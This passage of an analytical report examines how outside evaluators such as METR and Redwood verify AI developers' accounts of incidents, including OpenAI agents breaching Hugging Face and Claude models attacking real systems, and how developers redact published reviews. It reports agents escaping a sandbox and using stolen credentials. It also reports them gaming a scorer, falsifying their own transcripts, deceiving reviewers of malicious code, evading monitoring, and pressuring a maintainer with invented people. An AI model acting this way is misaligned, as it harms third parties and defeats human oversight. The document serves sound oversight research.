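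There is also much less to read. The four incidents involved seven runs, in each of which one copy of Claude worked alone for roughly 10 to 34 hours. People could plausibly read the important parts of those transcripts themselves instead of handing most of the work to AI agents, as METR had to at OpenAI. They would then have time for transcripts from outside the incident period, which could show whether the models had behaved similarly elsewhere, a question METR could not address at OpenAI.

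Anthropic and METR must both consent to any extension of the agreement, although Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary. METR therefore has no right to more time, which would matter if it found something damaging in the eighth week. The description of the access as "wide-ranging" is also Anthropic's, so METR will need to state in its eventual report what access it had in practice.

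This time, METR also starts with Anthropic's own explanation of the incidents, which Anthropic published in the same document that announced the agreement. The explanation includes Anthropic's experiments on the models and a search of its training for a root cause. This could save METR weeks of work and gives it specific claims to test, but it could also steer METR towards Anthropic's theory of biased reasoning and recklessness. METR could guard against this by having someone read the transcripts before reading Anthropic's analysis.

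### Access arranged in advance

Both of these agreements were made after the damage, whereas embedded evaluators have theirs in place beforehand. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) says that the company has started to give a team from METR "employee-like access". Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It wants evaluators to see this material, understand Anthropic's systems about as well as Anthropic does, and publish evidence and conclusions about the risks.

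Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware and office space, and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic is also encouraging its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which retells a TechCrunch report. The METR employees cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models.

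Those limits may not matter much for everyday risk assessment, but they could matter a great deal after a break-in. If an intruder reached customers' records, someone would have to look at those records to measure the damage. If Anthropic's lawyers directed the internal investigation, some of its most useful documents might be privileged. An agreement for embedded evaluators should set out in advance how these limits apply after an incident.

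The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and be open about any limits on access. An employee who thinks a safeguard failed through carelessness may not say so in front of a manager. A term allowing private interviews would have been useful in the OpenAI agreement too, since METR learned a good deal from talking to researchers there.

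Only METR has this level of access so far. CNA describes three tiers that Anthropic is developing:

- Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.
- The second tier comes with more information, and evaluators can publish without approval, subject to redactions.
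- The third tier adds employee-like access, with publication rights similar to those in the second.

Anthropic is also working with Faculty, Accenture's AI business, on model evaluations and adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. It is in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. If those discussions lead to an agreement, Hugging Face, the victim of another developer's agents, would help evaluate Anthropic.

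Starting new evaluators on small jobs makes some sense. Anthropic has said it wants them to learn how its models work and establish a working relationship first. But Anthropic decides who gets larger ones. It says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights after the current review, so SecureBio has a reason to keep Anthropic happy during the review. Published criteria for these decisions, or an outside body to apply them, would weaken that incentive.

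OpenAI has promised something similar, but less is known about its terms. METR and Redwood's three-week test of OpenAI's monitoring covered one system, so it was closer to a commissioned job than to standing access. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI plans to let outside groups test models during training, an earlier stage of development than the Hugging Face review reached. OpenAI says developers and assessors should agree on scope and access before testing begins and disclose their methods and conflicts of interest, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story.

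### What standing access solves

An evaluator who already works inside a developer can start on the day the developer discovers an incident. The evaluator does not need to negotiate dates, set up accounts or find out which researcher knows how a dataset was made. METR spent much of its second visit to OpenAI on that last task. An embedded team might also get to run a model before the developer restricts access to it, and would have some idea of how the model normally behaves.

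Standing access could also reduce the developer's control over scope. An evaluator with general access to internal systems can notice an incident that the company has not reported, or trace an agent's behaviour back to an earlier month. The contract determines how much control the developer keeps. If embedded evaluators have to negotiate a new scope after each incident, they are little better off than METR was in July.

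The main practical limit is the number of reviewers. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* collects reactions from the security industry. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs writes that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." In his view, reviewers with employee-level access also have as much to read as an employee, and a small team will use most of its capacity keeping up. He calls the arrangement a pilot and wants Anthropic to add embedded staff as its models become more capable. John Strand, owner of Black Hills Information Security, was much more enthusiastic and hopes the practice becomes standard among developers.

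An embedded team of six can investigate one incident properly if its members are allowed to put aside their other work, but it can't monitor a company whose latest search for break-ins covered 481 million transcripts. After an incident, the team would be most useful as a core that knows the systems and can direct additional reviewers. The contract should give those reviewers access quickly.

Reviewers may see more evidence without the public seeing more of it. In November, METR published its assessment of Anthropic's research, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

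### Closeness to the host, and fear of leaks to rivals

Embedded evaluators share an office with the people whose work they judge. They hear the company's explanations every day and may come to like the people who give them. Over time, they could start to see a risk as the company sees it, even if no one pressures them. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate, and METR promises to disclose any conflict of interest it can't remove. Neither rule helps much with a conflict that evaluators don't notice in themselves.

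Anthropic compares its arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks. Krell replies that the comparison works against Anthropic, because large banks get whole teams of examiners, rotating staff and decades of examined practice. Rotation would help here too, as would having someone who has never worked inside Anthropic check the team's conclusions. But bank inspectors answer to a regulator, which can send them back without the bank's goodwill. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI who now runs Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators have very privileged access and "know that it comes at a cost". More than 200 researchers have signed the open letter on conditions for evaluators, which calls for broad access and protection from retaliation.

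Anthropic and OpenAI fear that embedded staff could take proprietary information to rivals, according to the Reuters story in The Indian Express. The fear is reasonable, because there are few evaluators and the same organisations work for several developers. One measure under discussion is to have the developer's employees observe embedded teams as they work. This might prevent some leaks, but it would show the company which lines of inquiry the evaluators were following, and if observers sat in on interviews, METR could not hold the private ones it wants. It would be less intrusive to have evaluators use company laptops, as METR's team at Anthropic already does, and to log what each evaluator opens.

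Another proposal would prevent evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Its effect would depend largely on whether it applied to individuals or to organisations. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on pilot risk assessments. If the rule covered organisations, METR would have to choose one of them and could no longer compare agents from several developers, as it did in its May report. A rule for individuals would do less harm, but METR would need a separate team for each developer, and it already struggles to hire enough researchers.

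## Checking the developer's account against the evidence

A reviewer with good access can still reach the wrong conclusion. The developer may have handed over an unrepresentative part of the evidence, someone may have altered the records, or the reviewer may misread them. Jurkovic and colleagues had only Anthropic's risk report, so they could judge whether its argument was coherent but couldn't check the facts behind it. METR and Redwood had the underlying records of the Hugging Face attack, and they spent a good part of their six days checking how far they could trust those records.

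### Testing whether the evidence is complete

On its first two visits, METR worked with up to about 285 transcripts. OpenAI had picked them by searching for signs of intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. Such a search is a sensible way to find the agents that broke in, but it can easily miss agents that planned the work or assigned it to others. METR could not tell from the transcripts how many agents the search had missed.

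METR could estimate how complete the set of transcripts was by using the agents' message board, which OpenAI had copied separately. Each message was written during a run, so with a complete set METR could trace nearly every message to its transcript. METR picked 100 messages at random, leaving out fragments of files, and had an AI agent search the transcripts for the run that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the search found the run for only three of those.

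Three of the 15 messages (20%) were traceable, but with so few messages the true share could be quite different. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 48%. If the true share were at the lower end, a sample of 15 would contain three or more traceable messages only 2.5% of the time, and if it were at the upper end, the sample would contain three or fewer only 2.5% of the time. METR could reasonably warn OpenAI, as it did in its draft of August 7, that the transcripts seemed to contain a minority of the activity related to the attack, but it could not say whether they contained a twentieth of that activity or nearly half.

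OpenAI then searched more carefully for the same 15 messages and found authors for six of them. The confidence interval for 6 of 15 is 16% to 68%, so these messages alone no longer showed that most of the activity was missing. The interval accounts for chance in which messages were sampled but not for authors the search missed, and METR's first search had missed at least half of the authors it could have found.

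OpenAI settled the question with a larger random sample of 2,000 messages. It kept about 300 that were very clearly about attacking Hugging Face and traced 25% of them to the transcripts METR had. Because this search also missed some authors, OpenAI put the true share at roughly 30%. Although OpenAI was checking its own evidence, it had no obvious reason to exaggerate how incomplete that evidence was.

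Fifteen messages were enough to show that there was probably a problem, but not how big it was. METR had asked for broader data on August 3. OpenAI chose to continue with the existing transcripts and let METR describe their limits, because assembling everything would have taken substantial time. After the tracing tests, OpenAI collected a fuller set.

OpenAI chose the new transcripts by a much simpler rule. It took every ExploitGym run by either of the two models between July 7 and July 13 that contained the message board's address. That produced 1,196 transcripts, or about 1,300 with the earlier ones. The rule doesn't depend on anyone's judgment of what looks suspicious, and it picks up agents that read the board without posting to it.

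METR repeated the test with 100 messages of all kinds from the same week. It found the exact action that wrote 93 of them. For another six, it could identify the author but not the action, in some cases because the transcript ended too early. One message had no traceable author. (The rows of METR's published breakdown add up to 101, a slip that makes no difference to the result.)

| Test | Messages traced | Share | 95% interval |
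|---|---|---|---|
| METR's first search of about 285 transcripts | 3 of 15 | 20% | 4–48% |
| OpenAI's closer search for the same messages | 6 of 15 | 40% | 16–68% |
| OpenAI's larger sample, same transcripts | About 75 of 300 | 25% | 20–30% |
| METR's search of about 1,300 transcripts, author identified | 99 of 100 | 99% | 95–100% |
| The same search, exact action found | 93 of 100 | 93% | 86–97% |

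METR concludes that the agents in its final set wrote well over 95% of the relevant messages, and that the transcripts record a bit over 90% of those agents' activity on the board. The first figure is slightly higher than the sample alone supports, because the confidence interval starts just below 95%. If only about 15 of the new messages concerned the attack, as in the first sample, then finding all the agents who wrote them in the set would show only that it covered at least 78% of attack-related messages. But OpenAI selected transcripts by the same rule regardless of what the agents were discussing, so there is no particular reason to think that attack-related messages were covered less well than others.

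The second figure has some independent support. Resets of the agents' computing environments sometimes erased recent activity from the transcripts, and METR estimated by another method that 3–4% of activity had disappeared this way. The resets also erased the agents' memories. One agent found its own messages on the board and wrote that it did not remember sending them.

The test starts from messages, so it gives more weight to agents that posted often and misses any agent that joined the attack without using the board. Agents also passed files to one another through outside services and Hugging Face datasets, though METR's scans of the transcripts suggest that these channels carried a small minority of the communication. OpenAI wiped the earlier messages on July 6, and METR saw only one transcript from before that date. OpenAI attested that no critical steps occurred in the gap between June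 26 and July 6, but METR could not check this.

Without the missing transcripts, METR did not learn important facts until its last visit. It had taken "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages for a stage in one of their projects, but this was the name of an agent, usually one that had handed out hundreds of assignments. Agents had also successfully falsified some of their own records.

### Testing whether the records are authentic

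A complete set of records can still contain false ones. In this case, either OpenAI or the agents could have altered them.

OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and METR noticed no evidence of redaction. The tracing test also gives some support for this. If OpenAI had withheld a transcript, that agent's messages would have remained on the board without a traceable author, and METR found only one such message in 100. To hide the agent completely, OpenAI would have had to remove its messages too. But the test would not catch changes within a transcript. A developer could make those detectable by computing a digital fingerprint of each transcript as the system writes it and giving the fingerprints to an outsider, since any later edit would produce a different fingerprint.

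Agents altered records in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set, leaving entries that misreport what they did. Every case METR found was a small and obvious trial. Many more agents showed interest in tampering with their transcripts. At least 20% wrote about it in some way, and METR's earlier estimates, which used looser criteria, were around 50%.

The count of 96 is a minimum, because METR later noticed that the AI classifier that produced it had missed several cases, including one by the agent that founded the message board. More skilful tampering might leave no evidence. METR argues that if agents had gone that far beyond the crude trials it saw, some cases of intermediate quality should have turned up too. It looked for subtler falsifications and found none. It also saw no messages in which agents announced that they had managed one, though it didn't search for these thoroughly.

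The argument is fairly persuasive for the week METR studied. The agents shared their techniques on the board and did not seem interested in disguising their written reasoning. METR searched specifically for agents planning to manipulate their reasoning to fool the scorer and found no evidence of it. Investigators can catch an agent that falsifies its actions far more easily if it writes candidly about it, but they may not be able to rely on future models to do so.

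The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, which METR needed to tell which agents led and which followed. It estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see the time, such as in a website's response, and spaced the steps in between evenly. To check the method, METR hid some of the known times and compared them with its estimates. Most estimates were quite accurate, although a single slow action could make those around it less accurate.

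### Reading the evidence with AI

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. Even at a million tokens each, the full set would contain nearly a billion words, and one person reading eight hours a day would need more than 30 working years to read it. METR gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed large teams of other agents. They produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was also more than three people could check properly.

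METR ran 12 searches across the full set of transcripts, each for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving humans or helping other agents with nothing to gain. GPT-5.6 Sol went through each transcript, listed relevant passages and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another agent then read the highest-rated passages and a random selection of the others, followed up some of them in the transcripts and wrote a summary. The human reviewers read parts of these summaries, many of the agents' messages and selected stretches of transcript, a few of them chosen at random.

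The reviewers caught several errors, some of them late. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart. Another reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed the falsified records, which METR found only through follow-up work.

The analysis agent also made a subtler error. Another agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, with a description that made it look harmless, and the analysis agent didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When METR asked a second analysis agent to review the case, the second agent suggested that the first may have overstated the problem, because the other agents on the message board had approved the change. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol would often adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, a tendency that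 a second opinion from another copy of the same model does little to correct.

Another problem was that some of the attacking agents had run on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model used for the analysis. METR saw no specific case in which the model lied in its analysis, but is not confident that it would have noticed. METR also worried that reading about agents colluding might make the model more likely to collude with them.

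Anthropic has had similar trouble. The search that missed its fourth break-in relied on AI agents. Anthropic later tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness. They would have missed the Mythos 5 break-in, because the monitor judged from the model's written reasoning that the environment was a simulation and that nobody was being harmed. A human reader could make the same mistake, but would not have been trained the same way as the model.

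Another developer's model would be better for the second reading. OpenAI would be reluctant to send its transcripts to a competitor, but METR could run an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on computers inside OpenAI's offices. Even a somewhat weaker model could reread a random sample of the transcripts, and the reviewers could focus on the passages where the two models' results differed.

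METR believes that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. Some of METR's findings depend much more than others on the judgement of the AI, GPT-5.6 Sol. The figure of about 1,200 agents on the message board is close to the number of transcripts found by a plain text search. The figure of about 700 attackers depends on GPT-5.6 Sol's decisions about which agents took part. Statements about what the agents wanted depend even more on its judgement, because it selected and summarised the relevant passages.

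### What METR and Redwood found

While looking for ways to cheat on their impossible tasks, some of the agents found they could leave messages for one another. Within hours of the main board's founding on July 8, they worked out how to generate the secret data that counted as proof of success.

The agents didn't think they could use the data, because they had concluded from the ExploitGym paper that a scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained it in the wrong way. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so METR believes the agents could have submitted the data and received a perfect score. Instead, hundreds of them spent days trying to get past the check they expected.

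The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. The agents were looking for records of other ExploitGym runs stored there, which might show how the scorer worked. On July 10, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. Early the next morning it found a way to extract files from one of the company's servers, and in the afternoon another agent ran its own code there. By the morning of July 12, agents had reached private databases and code. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part.

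The agents joined the attack because they expected the results to be useful to everyone on the board, and because they were generally inclined to help other agents. Their reasoning shows that they knew the attack was out of scope and unethical. METR thinks stealing the answers to the test was not their main motive, and the chronology supports this, since the agents already had a way to produce the answers.

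Some agents with little budget left volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks but might teach the others something, and recruiters pressured those that hesitated. METR thinks the group achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even if it had run for a very long time. Testing one agent at a time would therefore have given a poor idea of the danger.

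METR's answer on concealment is more qualified. In the cases it saw, agents that reasoned about falsifying transcripts aimed to fool the automated scorer, not people. But the harmless-looking description on the malicious change was meant for a human reader. METR also searched for agents evading security monitoring, but it did not have time to read many of the results from the full set, so its examples come from the smaller set of about 285 transcripts. Another search, for agents trying to alert a human, found between three and six that briefly considered it, but none did so.

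The attack had largely subsided before anyone locked the agents out. At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all 11 that METR had identified as the most important coordinators. METR suspects that some external process killed them, but it doesn't know which. It is unclear how much further they would have gone otherwise.

### OpenAI's accounts beside the review

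OpenAI gave its account in stages. On July 21, it announced that some of its models had escaped an isolated testing environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and reached Hugging Face's systems, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026). It disclosed the earlier message boards and the later compromise of its own systems in the Black Hat talk, and published its full post-mortem on August 26.

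METR did not see that post-mortem in advance or check its claims, but readers can compare OpenAI's main statements with the evidence in the review.

| OpenAI's statement | What the review established | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Some of its models reached Hugging Face's systems | About 700 agents took part, roughly 95% of them running on one research model | Confirmed, with detail added |
| The models escaped through a previously unknown vulnerability | Agents reached the internet through the shared package repository, but the extent of the security compromise was out of scope | Partly confirmed |
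| The last meaningful attack on Hugging Face was on July 13 | The transcripts and Hugging Face's own account agree | Confirmed |
| Agents had used message boards since May | One transcript shows a board on June 26, and several OpenAI researchers gave the same date in May | Partly confirmed |
| Agents compromised more of OpenAI's systems after July 13 | Out of scope | Unchecked |
| A model first gained administrator access to the package repository on June 26 | METR read a transcript from that agent, but confirming that it was the first was out of scope | Unchecked |

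The review's clearest correction was to the evidence OpenAI supplied, not to a public statement. OpenAI had selected and shared about 285 transcripts from the attack, which turned out to contain roughly 30% of the relevant activity. METR also revised its drafts in response to OpenAI's feedback, correcting facts and changing tone and emphasis.

The review contributed most on motive and concealment, because both depend on the agents' reasoning. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the blogger thezvi (2026) was disappointed by OpenAI's post-mortem. He thought it mostly confirmed what people already knew and showed little self-reflection about decision-making or safety culture. He found METR's report far more revealing, but it could not provide the missing self-reflection because its seven questions did not cover OpenAI's decisions.

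This limitation matters most for the warnings that OpenAI may have missed, several of which appear in METR's chronology. An agent gained administrator access to the package repository on June 26, when agents were already leaving one another messages there. On July 4, heavy use by agents caused an outage, and OpenAI opened a security investigation the next day. It paused some evaluations, worked on the vulnerability and switched to a fresh copy of the repository. It approved a restart on July 7, but agents had a new message board by the evening of July 8.

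Most of these facts come from OpenAI, and METR could not judge whether the restart was reasonable. It also could not determine when OpenAI's staff learned about the earlier boards. Several researchers told METR that the models had tended to improvise such boards since at least May. The restart looks careless if someone at OpenAI knew this in May, but more like bad luck if the researchers worked it out only after the attack.

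OpenAI's post-mortem and METR's review also support each other less than two separate reports normally would. METR relied on OpenAI for transcripts and part of the technical chronology, and OpenAI based its post-mortem partly on METR's investigation. If both give the same number, one may have taken it from the other. Hugging Face's technical account comes from a different company's machines, so agreement with it is stronger evidence.

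### Anthropic's account, still without METR's verdict

METR has apparently not yet published its investigation of the four break-ins, so the best available check on Anthropic's September 9 account is Anthropic's July 30 account, which shows how much a quick investigation can get wrong.

Anthropic began reviewing transcripts on July 23 and identified the first three incidents the next day. A week after starting the review, it said publicly that Claude appeared to have attacked real systems because it believed they were part of a simulation. The evidence was that Claude had regularly said so in its reasoning. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based solely on Claude's own statements.

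In one of the experiments behind this change, Anthropic took the results of individual commands from the Mythos 5 transcript and showed them, without any context, to fresh copies of the same model. The fresh copies were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system than Mythos 5 had been during the incident. The model could therefore recognise the clues, but something about being in the middle of the task seems to have kept it from doing so. When Anthropic questioned Mythos 5 about the incident, the model was more likely to acknowledge possible harm if told that no outside observer would see its answer. This is a reason for METR not to take the model's answers at face value either.

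The completeness of the developer's account will be harder to test at Anthropic than it was at OpenAI. Anthropic filtered 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million that the filter picked out. The scan found the four known incidents again, but this is weak evidence that it would catch others. With only four cases, the 95% interval for the share of such incidents that the scan would catch runs from 40% to 100%, and Anthropic already knew what these four looked like.

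Random sampling wouldn't help much. Suppose METR read 3,000 of the transcripts the filter passed over and found no break-ins. The true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, which would mean more than 470,000 undetected break-ins. Nobody thinks there are nearly that many, but the sample couldn't rule it out. Sampling worked at OpenAI because METR wanted to know whether it had 30% of the messages or 95%. To test a search for a few rare events, METR would do better to plant transcripts of invented break-ins and see how many the scan finds.

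In July, the UK AI Security Institute's testing of Mythos 5 led to unauthorized actions on the live internet. There is more to compare in this case because the institute and Anthropic both published analyses on October 23, as Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. The model's task was to retrieve protected information from a simulated network. When its first attempts failed, it submitted malicious code to a real project on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, and invented people to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. Anthropic says the attack did not succeed.

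Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from a particular point in the transcript, and it began the attack in 83% of the reruns, compared with 0–13% for three other models. This fits Anthropic's claim in September that Mythos 5 was unusually prone to such behaviour. Neither organisation is an outsider, since Anthropic built the model and the institute ran the test, but their interests differ, and the institute has little reason to make Mythos 5 look good.

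The institute's findings also raise a question for METR about how to explain Mythos 5's behaviour. When Anthropic reran the model from points in the PyPI incident, it stopped only if the researchers gave it unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet. According to Kumari, the institute found that the model continued even after repeatedly receiving information that its targets were real people with no connection to the test, and that it often acknowledged the harm before going ahead. The experiments concerned different incidents and may have presented the evidence differently, so both results could be right. But if Mythos 5 will knowingly attack a real person, biased reasoning about simulations explains less of its behaviour than Anthropic's September account suggests.

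## Who controls what is published

METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a private report on the Hugging Face attack that quoted far more of the agents' reasoning than the public version does. OpenAI had the right to remove confidential material before publication, and used it. Developers that open their records to outsiders usually keep a similar right. How much readers can rely on a published review depends on how broad that right is and what the reviewers may say about its use.

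### Four levels of control

A developer's control over a review can take four forms, listed here from the weakest to the strongest:

1. Fact-checking only. The developer reads a draft and points out errors, and the reviewers decide what to change.
2. Redaction in listed categories. The developer can remove information, but only of the kinds that the contract names in advance, such as customers' data.
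3. Redaction of any non-public information. The developer can remove anything that is not already public.
4. Prior approval. The developer can stop the review from appearing at all.

A right to redact any non-public information is closer to prior approval than it sounds, because a review of internal records consists almost entirely of such information. A developer could keep cutting until nothing useful remained. OpenAI had this right over the Hugging Face review, but it had agreed at the outset that METR could describe the general scope and terms of the work. If OpenAI had cut everything else, METR could still have published a page listing its seven questions and stating that OpenAI had withheld the answers. Under prior approval, METR would have needed OpenAI's consent to publish even that page.

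| Review | Developer's control over publication | What reviewers can tell readers about cuts |
|---|---|---|
| METR's review of Anthropic's pilot sabotage report, October 2025 | Check for confidential information, under a nondisclosure agreement | METR described the process and reported that Anthropic changed nothing |
| METR's Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Not stated in METR's summary | Not stated |
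| Test of OpenAI's monitoring, July–August 2026 | Broad public summary only, with redaction of sensitive information | Reviewers could not independently disclose redactions |
| Hugging Face review, August 2026 | Redaction of any non-public information | Scope and terms, agreed descriptions of cuts, and a redaction summary statement |
| METR's investigation of Anthropic's four break-ins, agreed in September 2026 | Not stated in Anthropic's summary | Not stated |
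| METR's embedded team at Anthropic, October 2026 | Redaction in listed categories | METR can dispute cuts publicly without revealing the missing text |
| SecureBio's review of a chapter of Anthropic's August risk report | Prior approval | Not stated |
| METR's review of another section of that report, October 2026 | Reportedly prior approval | Anthropic reportedly made no redactions |
| METR's assessment of Anthropic's research, November 2026 | Redaction, with unclear limits | METR warned that key findings were missing |

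Every agreement with known terms lets the developer do more than check facts. The terms of the Frontier Risk Report are not fully known. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the access that four developers gave and mentions that the companies privately shared some of the incidents in the report, but it does not explain who could remove what.

The oldest agreement in the table relied partly on trust. In 2025, Anthropic argued in a pilot report that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed very little risk of sabotage, and asked METR to comment. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), a nondisclosure agreement required Anthropic to review the text before publication. METR had an informal understanding that Anthropic would check only for confidential information and would not approve the conclusions. Anthropic made no changes, but METR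 agreed that the risk was low, so the case was a weak test of that understanding.

### How the newer terms came about

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators who could publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But two people quoted in the Reuters story in The Indian Express said that as late as October 5, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Another source said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had moved on by October 8. Anthropic replied that Reuters' description did not fit all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and decided what to publish.

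The terms Anthropic announced on October 15 are the best for a reviewer of any in the table. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes the company as saying it cannot veto METR's publications but can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance. METR can then say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

How much Anthropic can remove depends largely on how the contract words those categories. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* gives customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture as examples. METR's team can't normally see any of these, so most redactions would presumably fall under other categories. Anthropic also regards information about training and computing power as commercially sensitive. If "training" is one of the categories, Anthropic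 could remove much of what a reader would need to understand why a model misbehaved.

It is also unclear whether these terms apply to METR's investigation of Anthropic's four break-ins. Anthropic's paragraph announcing the investigation agreement describes METR's access and the length of the work but doesn't mention publication. The October terms do cover incidents, but Anthropic made the two arrangements separately. It would be odd if METR could write more freely about Anthropic's everyday practices than about the break-ins.

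OpenAI told Reuters in October that it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of evaluators' reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. The test of its monitoring system that summer did not follow this practice. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the reviewers could not independently disclose those redactions. They did disclose this restriction, and said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

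Readers therefore need to know both what power a developer had over publication and how it used that power. Anthropic reportedly could have blocked the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues, whereas OpenAI could only redact the summary of the monitoring test. But readers can apparently assume that nothing is missing from the Anthropic review, while they can't tell whether OpenAI removed a trivial detail or an important finding from the summary.

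### What OpenAI removed from the Hugging Face report

METR quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning in its private report. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, citing intellectual property. METR paraphrased some of the others, marking the paraphrases with curly brackets and adding angle brackets where it was unsure what the agent had meant. In one passage, just after an agent succeeded in falsifying a line of its own transcript, the public report has "[Excitement]" in place of what was presumably an exclamation.

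A paraphrase usually shows what an agent planned to do. It is weaker evidence of the agent's motive, because the exact wording can show hesitation, or that the agent was repeating what another agent had told it. METR's answers about motive and concealment rest on passages like these. OpenAI has some reason to protect the raw reasoning, since rivals can learn from it how a model was trained and could use large amounts of it to train their own models. But 30 passages already show what this model's reasoning looks like, and another 70 short ones probably would not have helped a competitor much.

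The most serious cut that METR mentions is some context about how OpenAI trained and used the research model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI calls this model a "highly-persistent internal model". METR could not tell readers what sort of training made it persistent enough to spend days trying to fool a scorer, or whether OpenAI trains other models in the same way. METR could say only that, as it understood, nobody had built the model to demonstrate dangerous behaviour, and that the model was not "helpful-only", meaning trained without the usual refusals.

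Other omissions matter less. OpenAI removed some figures from METR's description of the transcripts' length, but METR could still give readers a rough idea of it. The agent that handed out hundreds of assignments appears as "PHASEONE[big]", with part of its name missing. The founder of the message board had called itself PHASEONE10841 after its task, so the missing part may be a number that reveals something about OpenAI's systems. METR gives only intellectual property as the reason. METR also left out some of the keywords that OpenAI had used to find transcripts, because they named outside services that nobody had publicly linked to the attack.

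### What a redaction summary statement tells the reader

METR states at the start of the report that, except where the text notes otherwise, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". This redaction summary statement is meant to help when a developer won't even let reviewers describe what it has removed.

When OpenAI wanted to remove something, METR first tried to agree with OpenAI on wording that would tell readers what kind of information was missing. The note about the research model's training is one example of such wording. If they had failed to agree, and METR had considered the information important to its conclusions, METR would have had to change the statement at the top. Readers would then have known that something important was missing, but not what it was.

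In this statement, METR does not claim that the redactions it mentions were unimportant, and the missing information about training may be very important. METR also does not claim to have mentioned every redaction, so OpenAI may have removed other details that METR thought readers could do without.

The statement also covers only METR's conclusions, which concern seven questions. OpenAI's decisions were outside those questions, so if METR had found evidence that a manager ignored a warning in June, OpenAI could have removed that evidence without making the statement false. There is no sign that this happened. A statement about redactions also cannot cover evidence that the developer never showed the reviewers.

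*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes METR's warning, in its November assessment of Anthropic's research, that Anthropic had redacted some of the key findings that most informed its conclusions about risk. METR's willingness to publish this warning makes its more reassuring August statement easier to believe, because readers would learn little from a reviewer that always reported that nothing important was missing.

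METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. According to thezvi, Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. Other researchers therefore can't check that analysis for mistakes. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that the redactions also kept METR from giving more detailed estimates of the acceleration.

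A redaction summary statement can fail because the contract rules it out, as the terms of OpenAI's monitoring test largely did. The reviewers may also misjudge what is important, or be too lenient because they want to keep the developer's goodwill, a pressure that METR has acknowledged. A detail that seems trivial during the review may also turn out to matter months later, when another model does something similar.

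If METR's embedded team wrongly calls a redaction unimportant, few people can catch the mistake. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that the team works in isolation, and that even METR researchers on other projects with Anthropic can't see its work. This is a sensible way to prevent leaks, but it also means the team's colleagues can't check its judgments about redactions.

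METR has used a fuller method elsewhere. For the 2025 pilot, Anthropic showed METR its own risk report with and without the planned redactions and asked for a public opinion on four points:

- the general nature and extent of the redactions;
- whether METR agreed with the publicly stated reasons for them;
- whether they struck a reasonable balance between Anthropic's interests and the public's interest in transparency;
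- whether they were material to any of METR's disagreements with the report.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) applied the four tests again. The statement at the start of the Hugging Face report covers only something like the last test, so readers don't know whether METR thought the limit of thirty passages was reasonable. Reviewers could easily apply all four tests to the redactions in their own reports, if the contract let them.

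### Good and bad reasons for secrecy

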